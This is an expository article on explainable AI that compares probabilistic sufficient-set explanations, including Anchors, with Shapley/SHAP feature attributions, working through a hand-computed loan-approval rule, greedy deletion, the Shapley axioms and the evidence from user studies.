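# Probabilistic explanations and Shapley feature scores: what each promises and where they disagree

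## The prediction being explained and the probabilities both methods read

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes. It might sort loan applications into accepted and rejected, or medical scans into healthy and diseased. The model receives each case as a list of features, such as an applicant's income or the brightness of a pixel. Many widely used classifiers, including neural networks and large collections of decision trees, combine these features in ways that nobody can follow by inspection. Explainable AI is a research field that tries to give reasons for what such models do. Much of its work is local, meaning it concerns one prediction for one case.

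A probabilistic explanation is a local explanation made of a short list of features and a probability. In *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025) give the example of a bank customer who asks why her loan application failed. Her explanation is a few features of her profile, chosen so that 95% of applicants who share them would also fail. A Shapley attribution gives every feature a number, and the numbers add up to the model's output for this case minus its average output. Most people encounter it through the software package SHAP. The two answers look different, but both methods use a similar computation. They hold some features at their present values, let the others vary, and record what happens to the output. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, call this procedure simulated feature removal and found it in 26 existing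 explanation methods.

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in game theory in 1953, as a rule for dividing what a group of players achieves together among the individual players. Lipovetsky and Conklin applied it to regression models in 2001. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied it to single predictions, and their 2010 method averages the model's output over uniformly drawn values of the features left out. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) then unified six existing methods under one additive form and named the result SHAP. The search for small sets of features that determine a prediction began separately. In its logical form, the chosen features guarantee the class. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) traces this form to two research teams working independently, with the first papers dating from 2018. In the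 same year, Ribeiro and colleagues published Anchors, a method that produces if-then rules and estimates their reliability by sampling. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2021) relaxed the logical guarantee to a probability and studied how hard it is to find the smallest set that meets this weaker requirement.

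### Fixing some features and drawing the rest

The features are numbered 1 to n, and the classifier f assigns a class to every combination of feature values. The instance x is the input whose prediction needs explaining, and f(x) is its class. For any set S of features, fixing S means holding its features at their values in x. The remaining features are free, and their values are drawn at random from a stated distribution.

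Subercaseaux and colleagues picture this as a form with blanks. A person who has a car, has no house, and may or may not have a pet becomes (1, 0, ⊥), where ⊥ marks the unknown entry. This partial instance has two completions, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Some completions of a partial instance will fall in the same class as x and some may not, and the quantity of interest is how often they do. Writing z for a randomly drawn case, the same-class probability is

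v(S) = Pr[ f(z) = f(x), given that z agrees with x on every feature in S ].

If S contains every feature, z must equal x, so v(S) = 1. If S is empty, v(S) is the share of all cases, under the chosen distribution, that are in the same class as x.

A set S of features is sufficient when fixing their values guarantees the class, whatever values the free features take. This is equivalent to v(S) = 1 if the distribution gives every completion a positive probability. When the draws come from a finite dataset, v(S) = 1 means only that the dataset contains no exception. For a threshold δ between 0 and 1, S is δ-sufficient when v(S) is at least δ, so the bank customer's explanation is a 0.95-sufficient set.

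Sufficient sets are also called "sufficient reasons". *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) lists "prime implicant explanations" and "abductive explanations" as synonyms too, though many authors reserve these two terms for sets that lose the guarantee if any feature is removed. Wäldchen and colleagues call a δ-sufficient set a "δ-relevant set". In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) focus on v, a value function that assigns a number to every set of features, and express the search for an explanation as the search for a minimal S with v(S) ≥ δ.

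The distribution is part of the definition, and authors choose it differently. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that the features are independent and uniformly distributed. Lundberg and Lee start from the distribution of the free features given the fixed ones, then offer independence as an optional assumption that simplifies the computation.

### A loan rule with two routes to acceptance

An invented lender makes these quantities easy to compute by hand. It looks at six yes-or-no features of an applicant:

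- feature 1, a steady income
- feature 2, a guarantor
- feature 3, collateral
- features 4, 5 and 6, three credit records, each of them good or not

The lender accepts anyone who has both a guarantor and collateral. It also accepts anyone with a steady income and at least two good credit records. It rejects everyone else. The applicant in question has all six features in her favour, so the lender accepts her. Each free feature is favourable with probability 1/2, independently of the others, so all 64 possible applicants are equally likely. Real applicants would not fit this assumption, since people with collateral probably tend to have better credit records, but it keeps the arithmetic short.

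Let A be the chance that a random completion qualifies through the guarantor and collateral, and B the chance that it qualifies through income and credit records. The two routes have no feature in common, so they succeed or fail independently. A completion ends in rejection only if both fail, which happens with probability (1 − A)(1 − B). Since the applicant's own class is "accepted",

v(S) = 1 − (1 − A)(1 − B).

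With nothing fixed, A is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. B requires a steady income, which has probability 1/2, and at least two good records out of three, which also has probability 1/2 because each record is independently good with probability 1/2. B is therefore also 1/4, and v(∅) = 1 − (3/4)² = 0.4375, or 28 of the 64 possible applicants. Fixing feature 4 changes only B. One good record is now certain, and at least one of the other two is good with probability 3/4. The probability of a steady income is still 1/2, so B rises to 3/8 and v({4}) to 0.53125.

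| Features fixed, S | A | B | Completions the lender accepts | v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/4 | 1/4 | 28 of 64 | 0.4375 |
| {1} income | 1/4 | 1/2 | 20 of 32 | 0.625 |
| {2} guarantor | 1/2 | 1/4 | 20 of 32 | 0.625 |
| {4} one credit record | 1/4 | 3/8 | 17 of 32 | 0.53125 |
| {1,2} income, guarantor | 1/2 | 1/2 | 12 of 16 | 0.75 |
| {1,4} income, one record | 1/4 | 3/4 | 13 of 16 | 0.8125 |
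| {2,3} guarantor, collateral | 1 | 1/4 | 16 of 16 | 1 |
| {1,4,5} income, two records | 1/4 | 1 | 8 of 8 | 1 |

By symmetry, collateral alone has the same value as a guarantor alone, and any credit record can stand in for any other.

Fixing only the income or only the guarantor gives v = 0.625, but the two differ once another feature is also fixed. Adding collateral to the guarantor makes acceptance certain, while adding it to the income raises v only to 0.75, because collateral belongs to the other route and still needs a guarantor. Adding a good credit record raises v to 0.8125 with the income but only to 0.6875 with the guarantor. Sometimes a feature adds nothing. Fixing records 4 and 5 gives 0.625, and fixing record 6 as well doesn't change that, since two good records already meet the requirement. Feature 4 therefore has 32 effects on v rather than a single one, one for each set of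 other features that might already be fixed.

In this example, fixing one more feature never lowers v, because every feature counts in the applicant's favour. In other cases it can. Subercaseaux and colleagues give a linear classifier with five binary features, weights 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1, and a threshold of 5. The instance (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) has a weighted sum of 6 and falls in class 1. With nothing fixed, the same-class probability is 1/4. Fixing feature 1 raises it to 1/2, but fixing feature 5 as well lowers it to 3/8, because feature 5 is present in the instance and has a negative weight.

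### The expected output and its relation to v

Shapley attributions usually start from a slightly different quantity, the expected output with S fixed:

e(S) = the average of f(z) over random cases z that agree with x on every feature in S.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP scores from this average. They say the scores explain how to get from the base value e(∅), the prediction made without knowing any of the features, to the model's output for x.

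For a classifier whose output is 1 or 0, the average output is the probability of class 1. If the lender codes acceptance as 1, then e(S) and v(S) are equal in every row of the table. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) states the general result that when a 0/1 classifier puts the instance in class 1, the function that returns 1 for inputs in the same class as the instance and 0 for all others is the classifier itself.

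For an instance in class 0, the same-class probability v(S) is 1 − e(S), where e(S) is the average output. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, use a decision tree on four binary features and explain the instance (0, 0, 0, 0), whose class is 0. Fixing features 1 and 4 leaves four possible cases with an average output of 2/4, so the same-class probability is 1/2. Fixing features 3 and 4 leaves four cases with an average of 1/4, so the probability is 3/4. Adding a feature changes v and e by equal amounts in opposite directions. Shapley values depend only on these changes, so replacing e with v reverses the scores' signs but keeps their sizes. Under the usual convention, which *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) sets out, a large positive score means that the feature's value pushes the classifier towards acceptance. With v, it means that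 the value pushes the classifier towards the instance's own class, which is rejection for a rejected applicant.

With three or more classes, or with a model that outputs a probability instead of a class, e and v can differ in more than sign. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, point out that the expected output can distinguish a prediction barely over the decision threshold from one made with 99% confidence, while the same-class probability cannot. Both methods can still use v. Létoffé and colleagues compute Shapley values from a new output that equals 1 if a case has the same class as the instance and 0 otherwise. The expected value of this output with S fixed is v(S) for any number of classes.

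Once the scored output is "same class as now", a δ-sufficient set and a Shapley attribution summarise one function, v. Wäldchen and colleagues had already written down the connection for 0/1 classifiers. They measure the value of a set as ν(S) = e(S) − e(∅), its gain over the average output, and show that

v(S) = 1 − | ν(S) + e(∅) − f(x) |.

For the applicant's income and one credit record, ν is 0.8125 − 0.4375 = 0.375, and the formula correctly returns 1 − |0.375 + 0.4375 − 1| = 0.8125. They also maintain that the tasks remain "considerably different", because a Shapley value distributes the worth of coalitions among their members, whereas their own problem is to find a small coalition whose worth is high enough. Covert and colleagues classify methods by how they remove features, which model behaviour they examine, and how they summarise the result. Under this classification, the two methods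 also differ only in the summary, since they remove features in the same way and examine the same behaviour.

With δ set at 0.8, no single feature in the loan rule reaches the threshold, but four pairs do: guarantor with collateral, and income with any one of the three credit records. Any of these pairs is an acceptable explanation, and a search that finds one does not need to measure how much each feature in it contributed.

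A Shapley attribution divides the whole rise in v from 0.4375 to 1, a total of 0.5625, among six features. If the features are added one at a time, starting with income and then records 4 and 5, each of these three raises v by 0.1875 and the rest add nothing. If the guarantor comes first and the collateral second, they add 0.1875 and 0.375, and income then adds nothing. There is no reason to prefer either order, so the Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over all 720 possible orders. The average uses the value of v for all 64 sets of features, including many that nobody would offer as an explanation. It reduces those 64 values to six scores, and in general the scores do not determine which sets reach 0.8.

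## The case for naming a few features and a probability

Advocates of sufficient sets would give the applicant one of those sets together with its probability. One argument for this is that anyone with access to the model can check the explanation. To test the rejected bank customer's 95% explanation, they can hold the named features at her values, draw the others from the stated distribution, and count the rejections. If the model rejects only 80% of these cases, the bank's explanation was wrong. A Shapley score of 0.1 for her income offers no comparable test. Someone could recompute the score, but it implies nothing definite about any other applicant.

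Bassan and colleagues add that people actually ask what is enough to justify a prediction, and that a sufficient set answers this question. They think additive scores are often hard to interpret. Marques-Silva argues from the consequences of mistakes, using the example of an explanation that fits both an approved loan application and a declined one. He considers such explanations useless in practice. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, use the same example and conclude that people should avoid methods that work without access to the model's internals, including SHAP, in high-risk settings.

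Taken strictly, this last argument also rules out most probabilistic explanations. If v(S) is 0.95, then 5% of completions fall in the other class, so the explanation is consistent with both outcomes. Izza and colleagues accept this loss of rigour to get shorter explanations. A weaker version of the argument still holds, because the applicant learns how often the explanation fails, and that figure follows from the model and the distribution, not from a rough approximation of the model.

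### How much shorter the explanation becomes

A guarantee of certainty has to hold for every completion, even the most improbable, so it can require a long list of features. Subercaseaux and colleagues say that more than nine features are probably too many for a person to use, citing the psychologist George Miller's 1956 paper on short-term memory. They then construct a model in which certainty requires 251 features but near-certainty requires only one.

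The model has 1,000 yes-or-no features. Feature 1 has weight 1,000, each of the other 999 has weight 1, and the model assigns class 1 when the weights of the features that are present add up to at least 1,250. All features are present in the instance, so the total is 1,999 and the class is 1. A sufficient set must include feature 1, because the other 999 features can't reach 1,250 without it. It must also include at least 250 of the other features to guarantee the remaining 250, so the smallest sufficient set has 251 features.

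If only feature 1 is fixed and each of the others is present with probability 1/2, an average of 499.5 of the others will be present, and the class changes only if fewer than 250 are. Subercaseaux and colleagues show that v({1}) is above 0.999999. This figure is cautious, since Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent draws, puts the chance of a change of class below 1 in 10⁵⁴. No set of features that leaves out feature 1 can raise v above 1/2. It seems reasonable to say that the instance is in class 1 because of feature 1, and that the other 250 features in the sufficient set only exclude cases that almost never occur.

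This model was chosen to make the gap as wide as possible. Wang and colleagues measured the gap on real census data, with a classifier that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They kept 11 features so that they could find the smallest sufficient sets by trying every combination. Guaranteeing the predicted class required 4.3 features on average, while two features were enough to give an average probability of 0.95 that the class would stay the same. This reduction is much smaller than 251 to 1, but a two-feature explanation is still easier to take in than one with four or five.

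### Smallest sets and subset-minimal sets

A short explanation should contain no unnecessary features, and the literature has two main definitions of this. A δ-sufficient set is smallest if no other δ-sufficient set has fewer features. It is subset-minimal if none of its proper subsets is δ-sufficient. Every smallest set is subset-minimal, but a subset-minimal set can be larger than a smallest one.

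In the loan rule, the guarantor and collateral, {2,3}, are the only set of at most two features with v above 0.8125, so {2,3} is the only smallest set for any δ above 0.8125.

The set {1,4,5}, income and two credit records, also guarantees acceptance and is subset-minimal at δ = 0.95. Removing either record lowers v to 0.8125, and removing the income lowers it to 0.625. The four subset-minimal sets at this threshold are {2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,4,6} and {1,5,6}.

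Finding a smallest set can require searching a very large number of combinations. Izza and colleagues describe a faster procedure, greedy deletion, which starts with all the features and considers them one at a time. If v stays at or above δ without a feature, the procedure drops it permanently. Otherwise it keeps the feature. The following run uses δ = 0.95 and considers the guarantor first.

| Feature considered | Set without it | v of that set | Decision |
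|---|---|---|---|
| 2 guarantor | {1,3,4,5,6} | 1 | drop |
| 3 collateral | {1,4,5,6} | 1 | drop |
| 6 credit record | {1,4,5} | 1 | drop |
| 5 credit record | {1,4} | 0.8125 | keep |
| 4 credit record | {1,5} | 0.8125 | keep |
| 1 income | {4,5} | 0.625 | keep |

The procedure returns {1,4,5}. Dropping the guarantor made no difference at the time, because income and credit records still secured the loan, but it meant the procedure could no longer return {2,3}. If the procedure considers income first, it drops income and must then keep both the guarantor and the collateral, because removing either one lowers v to 0.75. It then drops all three credit records and returns {2,3}.

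Bassan and colleagues use a version that always drops the feature whose removal leaves v highest. This doesn't help here because all six possible first deletions leave v at 1, so whether the explanation has two features or three depends on how the program breaks ties.

### When fixing a feature lowers the probability

Greedy deletion stops when removing any one remaining feature would take v below δ. Izza and colleagues call such a set locally minimal. For the loan applicant, locally minimal sets are also subset-minimal, because removing more features never raises v. Removing more features can raise v in other models, such as the earlier linear classifier with five features.

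A simpler example has two features, the instance (1, 0), and the rule "x1 or x2", which assigns class 1 if at least one feature is 1. With nothing fixed, three of the four cases are in class 1, so v is 0.75. Fixing x2 at 0 leaves the cases (0, 0) and (1, 0), only one of which is in class 1, so v falls to 0.5. The value of x2 is therefore evidence against the instance's own class. Fixing x1 at 1 as well raises v to 1.

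If v can fall as more features are fixed, testing one deletion at a time may miss a smaller set. For example, an invented payment filter checks the card's country and the delivery country, each equally likely to be any of ten countries. It approves a payment if both countries are Norway or if neither is. For a payment with a Norwegian card and a Norwegian address, fixing both features gives v = 1. Fixing only the card's country gives 0.1, because approval then requires delivery to Norway, and fixing only the address also gives 0.1. With δ at 0.8, greedy deletion therefore keeps both features. But the filter approves 82 of the 100 possible combinations (81 without Norway and one with Norway twice), so v(∅) is 0.82. The pair is locally minimal but not subset-minimal, because the empty set already meets the threshold.

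This can't happen with "x1 or x2", even though v falls there too. That rule is a linear model, since it checks whether x1 + x2 is at least 1. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that in linear models with independently drawn features, every locally minimal set is subset-minimal. This is because each feature either helps the class or hurts it, regardless of which others are fixed.

To prove this by contradiction, suppose that S is locally minimal but has qualifying proper subsets, and let T be the largest of them. T must lack at least two features of S, because no single deletion from a locally minimal set leaves a qualifying subset. Take one of the missing features. If it helps the class, adding it to T gives a larger qualifying proper subset, which contradicts the choice of T. If it hurts, removing it from S doesn't lower v, which contradicts the local minimality of S. This reasoning fails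 in the payment filter, because fixing the card's country hurts when the address is free and helps when the address is fixed.

Izza and colleagues ran greedy deletion on decision trees and several other kinds of classifier, and found that the locally minimal sets it returned were usually subset-minimal. Bassan and colleagues show that locally minimal sets are always subset-minimal if v(S) is averaged over all instances, because that average never falls when S grows. But the average describes the model as a whole, so it doesn't answer the applicant's question about her own case.

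### Anchors and probabilistic sufficient explanations

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) designed if-then rules, called anchors, for models whose internals are unavailable. The instance being explained must satisfy the rule. For the review "This movie is not bad", the anchor is the presence of "not" and "bad". To test it, the method keeps these two words, replaces others with random words of the same part of speech, and checks that the model still predicts a positive review at least 95% of the time. An anchor can also use a range of values. For example, a credit score of 649 or less is enough for one model to predict a bad loan.

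An anchor has a precision and a coverage. Precision is the probability that the model predicts the same class for a random case that satisfies the rule. When the rule fixes features at their exact values, this is v(S). Coverage is the probability that a random case satisfies the rule. Ribeiro and colleagues define the best anchor as the rule with the greatest coverage among those that very probably meet the precision threshold, and *MAnchors* (2025), a later paper on speeding up the method, keeps this definition. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the default implementation instead looks for the shortest rule, because calculating coverage takes a lot of computation and shorter rules tend to cover more cases.

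In the loan rule, the shorter explanation also covers more applicants. A quarter of all applicants have both a guarantor and collateral, while an eighth have an income and good records 4 and 5. But if only one applicant in ten had a guarantor, the shorter explanation would cover 5% of applicants and the longer one would still cover 12.5%. Both would still guarantee acceptance, so a lender that wanted an explanation covering many applicants should then prefer the longer one.

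The search for an anchor works in the opposite direction to greedy deletion. It starts with an empty rule, which every case satisfies, and forms candidates by adding one condition. The method estimates each candidate's precision from random cases, drawing more of them for the candidate with the best average so far and for the rival that could still turn out to be better. Once it has identified the best candidate with enough confidence, it compares that candidate's precision with the threshold and adds another condition if the precision is too low.

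On the loan rule, income, guarantor and collateral tie at 0.625 after the first step. A search that continues with income reaches 0.8125 and then stops at {1,4,5}. One that continues with the guarantor finds {2,3} immediately. Beam search, which keeps several candidates at each step, removes the dependence on this tie.

Ribeiro and colleagues argue that such rules have a clear advantage over scores. Their example uses LIME, their earlier method, which approximates the model near one instance by a weighted sum of features. For the review that contains "not bad", LIME gives "not" a positive weight. A reader might carry this over to a review that contains "not good", where "not" has the opposite effect. The weights don't show where they stop applying, whereas an anchor applies only when all its conditions hold. SHAP scores also consist of one number per feature for one instance, so using them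 to guess what the model will do on other instances carries the same risk.

Wang and colleagues object that Anchors tests its rules on artificially altered cases, some of which would rarely or never occur. They instead learn a model of the data distribution from which they can compute probabilities exactly. In their method, probabilistic sufficient explanations, the user sets a maximum number of features rather than a threshold δ. Within that limit, the method looks for the set of features with the highest expected output for the instance's class. If several sets tie, it chooses the one whose feature values are most common in the data.

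The expected output also gives a lower limit for the same-class probability. Suppose a classifier outputs a probability and accepts at T or above. Let E be the expected output with S fixed, and U the highest output that any completion could receive. Wang and colleagues prove that for an accepted instance

v(S) > (E − T) / (U − T).

With T = 0.5, E = 0.9 and U = 1, v(S) must be greater than 0.8. Rejected completions contribute less than 0.5 each and accepted ones at most 1, so an average of 0.9 requires many accepted completions.

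Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 images of handwritten 3s and 5s, which a classifier had to tell apart. They asked Anchors for a precision of 0.95. When they kept each anchor's pixels fixed and drew the rest from their learned distribution, the classifier kept its prediction with an average probability of only 0.66. Their own explanations averaged 0.86 with the same number of pixels and 0.99 with ten. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they judged both by a distribution that only theirs had used in its search. In the same comparison on the census data, Anchors reached 0.98 with about two features. The image result is still a serious warning, because a user who reads "95%" would assume it refers to realistic images.

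### Whether people predict the model better

The practical claim is that people understand a model better when they receive a few decisive features. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this in 2018 by asking people to predict what a model would do with new cases. Some participants had seen anchors, while others had seen linear explanations or none. The main measure was human precision, the share of correct predictions among the cases where people felt able to predict the model. People with anchors had higher precision and needed less effort than the others. But the measure doesn't penalise people for declining to predict, which suits a method whose rules apply clearly to a limited number of cases.

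Bassan and colleagues cite this study and two others as evidence that sufficient sets and related explanations improve human prediction more than additive scores do. Later work is less favourable. Hase and Bansal, in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), measured how much people's accuracy changed after they saw one of several kinds of explanation, including LIME and Anchors. When people had to predict the model's output for a given case, LIME improved their accuracy more than twice as much as any other method did, according to *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022). Hase and Bansal's study consisted of 39 tests, with as few as three in some conditions, so it can't settle the matter either. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations* found the same advantage for LIME when a trained algorithm replaced the human participants, and suggested that SHAP might do well at this task too.

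*Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) discusses the conflicting results and favors Anchors, arguing that an if-then rule fits the way people reason logically. This is a plausible reason for Anchors to have an advantage, but whether it has one is still in doubt.

The evidence on SHAP is just as limited. In *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023), 89 people predicted a model's output before and after seeing SHAP explanations, and their average accuracy barely changed, from 72.4% to 71.9%. The experiment had no rule-based explanations for comparison. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) included Anchors, two kinds of SHAP plot and three other visualisations in one user study. It measured comprehension, perceived bias and trust, and reported that better comprehension went with lower trust in biased models. That finding is useful for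 exposing unfair models, but the study didn't test whether three features and a probability help people predict a model better than a full list of SHAP scores. None of these experiments that measured prediction included both Anchors and SHAP.

### Choosing δ and choosing among sets

Critics can fairly say that δ is arbitrary. In the loan rule, income and one credit record explain the acceptance at δ = 0.8 but not at δ = 0.85, and nothing about the lender or the applicant determines which threshold is right. A low δ can also make an explanation uninformative. For "x1 or x2" at δ = 0.75, the empty set qualifies because three quarters of all cases are in class 1. Similarly, a 95% guarantee for a rejection is unimpressive if the lender rejects 94% of all applicants, so an explanation should include v(∅) as well as v(S).

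Subercaseaux and colleagues reply that the choice depends on who needs the explanation. A customer would hardly care whether the figure is 95% or 94.9997%, and would rather have a shorter list. A bank that has promised 95% might face legal trouble if it delivered less, so it should aim slightly higher. Wang and colleagues' search avoids the choice because it can record the best set it finds at each size. For the loan applicant, this would give probabilities of 0.4375 with no features, 0.625 with one and 1 with two, and she could see that the second feature is worth having.

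However, requiring a slightly higher probability can make an explanation much longer. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that for any δ below 1 and any increase in it, however small, there are linear models with d features in which the smallest set grows by a factor of nearly √d. In a variant of their thousand-feature model, feature 1 has a weight of 10,000, another 10,000 features each have a weight of 1, and the threshold is 15,000. With feature 1 fixed, the class depends on whether at least half of the small features are present, so v({1}) is just over 0.5. Each small feature barely changes the odds, so raising v to 0.6 requires fixing about 25 of them, and the explanation grows from one feature to about 26. This is a deliberately constructed worst case, and the theorem doesn't show how often real models behave this way. But an explanation may be long because of the chosen δ and not because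 the decision is complex.

Several sets may also qualify, and the applicant might receive any of them. The thousand-feature model has more than 10²⁴⁰ smallest sufficient sets, since any 250 of the 999 small features are sufficient. Lowering δ slightly, to 0.999999, leaves {1} as the only subset-minimal set. In the loan rule, however, a lower threshold adds alternatives, since {2,3} is the only smallest set at 0.95 but one of four at 0.8. Each of these sets supports a true statement about the model, so none of them misleads the applicant. But whoever runs the search can influence which one she gets, and a lender might prefer to mention her guarantor and leave out her income.

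The features outside the set are the more serious difficulty. An applicant who receives {2,3} learns nothing about her income or her credit records, although they would have secured the loan without the guarantor. She may wrongly conclude that she would be refused without her guarantor, because people can easily confuse what is enough for acceptance with what is needed for it. Bassan and colleagues treat what is needed separately, through contrastive reasons, which are sets of features whose change can alter the prediction. Income and guarantor form one such set for this applicant, because she would be refused if she lost both, but not if she lost only one.

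## The case for dividing the prediction among all features

Advocates of Shapley scores start with the features that a short explanation leaves out. Suppose the lender also accepts a second loan applicant, who has a guarantor, collateral and three good credit records but no steady income. A guarantor and collateral are enough in both cases, so both applicants could receive the explanation {2,3}, which has a probability of 1. Neither would learn whether income counted for or against them. A Shapley attribution gives income a score of 0.153 for the first applicant and −0.153 for the second.

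Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, wanted to provide this kind of account for any classifier. They started from naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the features as separate pieces of evidence, so a user can see how much each one counts for or against a class. In their example, the classifier puts a Titanic passenger's chance of survival at 32% before it has any details about her and at 67% with them. Being a woman accounts for the whole increase. Travelling in third class counts against her, and being an adult counts slightly against her. Štrumbelj and Kononenko say that doctors often use naive Bayes largely because its predictions can be explained in this way. A general method would produce the same kind of list for a neural network, and users would not have to learn a new form of explanation whenever a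 better model replaced the old one.

The signs of the scores matter most when features push the prediction in opposite directions. The later paper *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2014) uses the linear model 2x1 − 3x2 + 4, with both features uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The output for the instance (1/2, 1/3) equals the average output, 4, because the first feature raises the output by 1 and the second lowers it by 1.

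### Averaging over every order of adding features

In a linear model with independent features, a feature contributes the same amount whichever other features are fixed. In the loan rule, its contribution depends on which others are fixed, so the method has to combine many different contributions into one score. Earlier general methods used only one of these contributions, the change in output when a single feature becomes unknown and all the others stay fixed. Štrumbelj and Kononenko show how this fails for the rule "x1 or x2" and the instance (1, 1). Hiding either feature alone changes nothing because the other is still 1, so both score 0, although together they raise the probability of class 1 from 3/4 to 1. The first loan applicant's six features would also all score 0, because she would still qualify if any one of them were unknown.

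The Shapley value uses the contributions to all sets. For feature i out of n features, it is

φᵢ = the sum, over all sets S that do not contain i, of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i to S, and the first is the weight on that contribution. The weight is the probability that, in a random order of all the features, exactly the features in S come before i. There are |S|! ways to order the features before i, (n − |S| − 1)! ways to order those after it, and n! orders of all n features.

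In the loan rule, for example, income can be added to the set S = {2,4}, which contains the guarantor and one credit record. With these two fixed, A (the guarantor and collateral route) is 1/2 and B (the income and credit records route) is 3/8, so v({2,4}) = 1 − (1/2 × 5/8) = 0.6875. Fixing income as well raises B to 3/4, so v({1,2,4}) = 1 − (1/2 × 1/4) = 0.875. Income therefore contributes 0.1875 to this set. The guarantor and the record can come first in 2 orders, and the three remaining features can follow income in 6 orders, so this contribution occurs in 12 of the 720 orders and has a weight of 1/60. It adds 0.1875/60, or 0.003125, to the score for income.

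Income has 32 such contributions. We can add them up more quickly because a feature is equally likely to come first, second or in any later position. The score is therefore a simple average of six values, one for each possible count of features already fixed, from zero to five.

| Features already fixed | Average contribution of income | Of the guarantor, or of collateral | Of one credit record |
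|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.09375 |
| 1 | 0.21875 | 0.19375 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.175 | 0.0875 |
| 3 | 0.1875 | 0.125 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.153125 | 0.121875 | 0.0552 |

The six scores add up to 0.5625, the total increase in v. Income scores highest because the second route to acceptance always requires it, along with any two of the three credit records.

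For the second applicant, the guarantor and collateral score 0.3125 each, each credit record scores about 0.030, and income scores −0.153. These scores also add up to 0.5625. The guarantor and collateral score much higher than before because she cannot qualify by the other route. The small positive scores for her credit records are harder to defend, since good records cannot secure a loan without a steady income. Marques-Silva and Huang object that Shapley values can even rank such features above ones the prediction needs.

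### Four axioms and one solution

Averaging over all orders may seem like only one reasonable choice among many. The main theoretical argument for it is a theorem that Shapley proved in 1953. It concerns value functions that start at zero, so v(S) here means the gain over v(∅). The theorem states that only one way of assigning scores satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the value of the full set of features.
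- Symmetry: two features that contribute equally to every set containing neither of them get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that changes the value of no set it joins gets 0.
- Additivity: if a value function is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores under those two.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko explain what the first three axioms mean for predictions. Efficiency puts the scores on a common scale, which makes them easier to compare across instances and models. Symmetry ensures that features with identical influence get equal scores, and the dummy axiom ensures that features with no influence get a score of zero.

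Štrumbelj and Kononenko's derivation also helps show why only one solution exists. They define the interaction of a set as the part of its gain that its smaller subsets do not account for. In the loan rule, the guarantor, collateral and income each gain 0.1875 alone. The guarantor and collateral gain 0.5625 together, so their interaction is 0.1875. Income and the guarantor gain only 0.3125 together, so their interaction is −0.0625. It is negative because they belong to alternative routes and partly replace each other. Štrumbelj and Kononenko divide each interaction equally among its members and prove that the totals are the Shapley values.

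The axioms force this equal division. Additivity allows each interaction to be treated as a separate value function, which assigns a fixed amount to every set that contains all its members and 0 to every other set. Features outside the interaction are dummies, so they get 0. Those inside it are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares, and efficiency requires the shares to add up to the fixed amount.

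Additivity is the axiom that critics question most. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that game theorists have called it "mathematically convenient" and less innocuous than the other axioms. Without it, other rules become possible, including one that gives nothing to dummy features and divides the total equally among the rest. For the first loan applicant, every feature would then get 0.09375, and a single credit record would count as much as her income. This rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry and dummy, but it is nearly useless as an explanation. Kumar and colleagues accept that additivity is necessary for meaningful scores in additive models, such as linear ones, but doubt that it makes sense for models whose features interact. Additivity does have a practical use for those models,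 since the scores for a model that averages the outputs of 100 decision trees are the averages of the scores for the individual trees.

### Local accuracy, missingness and consistency

Lundberg and Lee justify SHAP with a different list of properties. Their explanations consist of a base value plus a score for each feature present in a simplified version of the input. Local accuracy requires the base value and the scores to add up to the model's output, which is the same requirement as efficiency. *Explainable AI for Trees*, a 2019 paper on SHAP for tree-based models, calls this property "additivity", though it is not the additivity axiom above. Missingness requires a feature absent from the simplified input to score 0, whereas the dummy axiom concerns features that are present but have no effect. Missingness imposes no constraint when every feature is present, as in the loan rule.

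Consistency is the most distinctive of the three. It requires that a feature's score not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every set. For example, if the lender stopped accepting applicants because they had a guarantor and collateral, income would contribute at least as much to every set as it does now, and its score for the first applicant would rise from 0.153 to 0.406. A method that lowered the score after such a change would be hard to trust when comparing two versions of a model.

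Lundberg and Lee claim that only the Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. They rely on a 1985 theorem by the economist Peyton Young, which also requires symmetry, and incorrectly argue that symmetry is redundant in their setting. Van Batenburg's bachelor's thesis, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), gives a counterexample that adds the features in one fixed order and scores each by its contribution when it is added. In the loan rule, the order could be income, records 4, 5 and 6, guarantor, collateral. Income and records 4 and 5 then score 0.1875 each, and the other three features score 0. The scores add up correctly. They are also consistent, because each score is a single marginal contribution and cannot fall if all of that feature's contributions rise or stay the same. But record 4 scores 0.1875 and record 6 scores 0, even though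 the lender treats them identically.

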